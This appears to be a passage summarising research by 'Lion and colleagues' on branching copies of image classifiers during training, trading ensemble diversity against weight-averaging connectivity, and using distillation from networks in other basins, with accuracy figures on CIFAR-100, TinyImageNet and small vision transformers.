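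Branching time controlled the trade-off between diversity and connectivity, while the learning rate schedule and batch size stayed the same. Copies of the CIFAR-100 network that branched earlier were more diverse but less connected, and all five could be averaged together only if they branched after about epoch 40 of 190. Branching later than that made the copies more alike. Branching time in this experiment, like noise in Zhang and colleagues' sweep, therefore determined how far the copies drifted apart.

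To test whether one basin contains more diverse solutions than ordinary training reaches, Lion and colleagues used networks from other basins as teachers. They branched one network as before, but used distillation, training each copy mostly to imitate a different teacher's predictions. This raised the ensemble's accuracy to 77.6% on CIFAR-100 and 62.6% on TinyImageNet, close to the 78.2% and 62.9% of the ensemble trained from five random starts. The copies' weights could still be averaged with little or no loss of accuracy.

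Some of the improvement came from better individual networks, because imitation raised their average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.5% to 75.3%. As a check, the group added the same kind of training to the ensemble of random starts, and that ensemble improved by only 0.3 points. Most of the extra accuracy therefore seems to come from what the copies learned from other basins.

For small vision transformers, the same method closed less of the gap. On CIFAR-100, the branched ensemble reached 57.8% accuracy, the distilled one 58.7%, and the ensemble from five random starts 59.9%. Reordering neurons to bring the five ResNets into one basin didn't work either, since averaging the aligned networks still lowered accuracy by 41 points on CIFAR-100.

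The distillation result qualifies a finding from *Deep Ensembles* (2019), that independently trained networks differ more in their predictions than equally accurate networks sampled around one solution. Lion and colleagues point out that those samples started from a finished solution, whereas their copies branched soon after the basin was settled, with most of training still ahead. But they needed networks from other basins to find the diverse solutions, so they haven't shown that changing the learning rate or batch size would find them.
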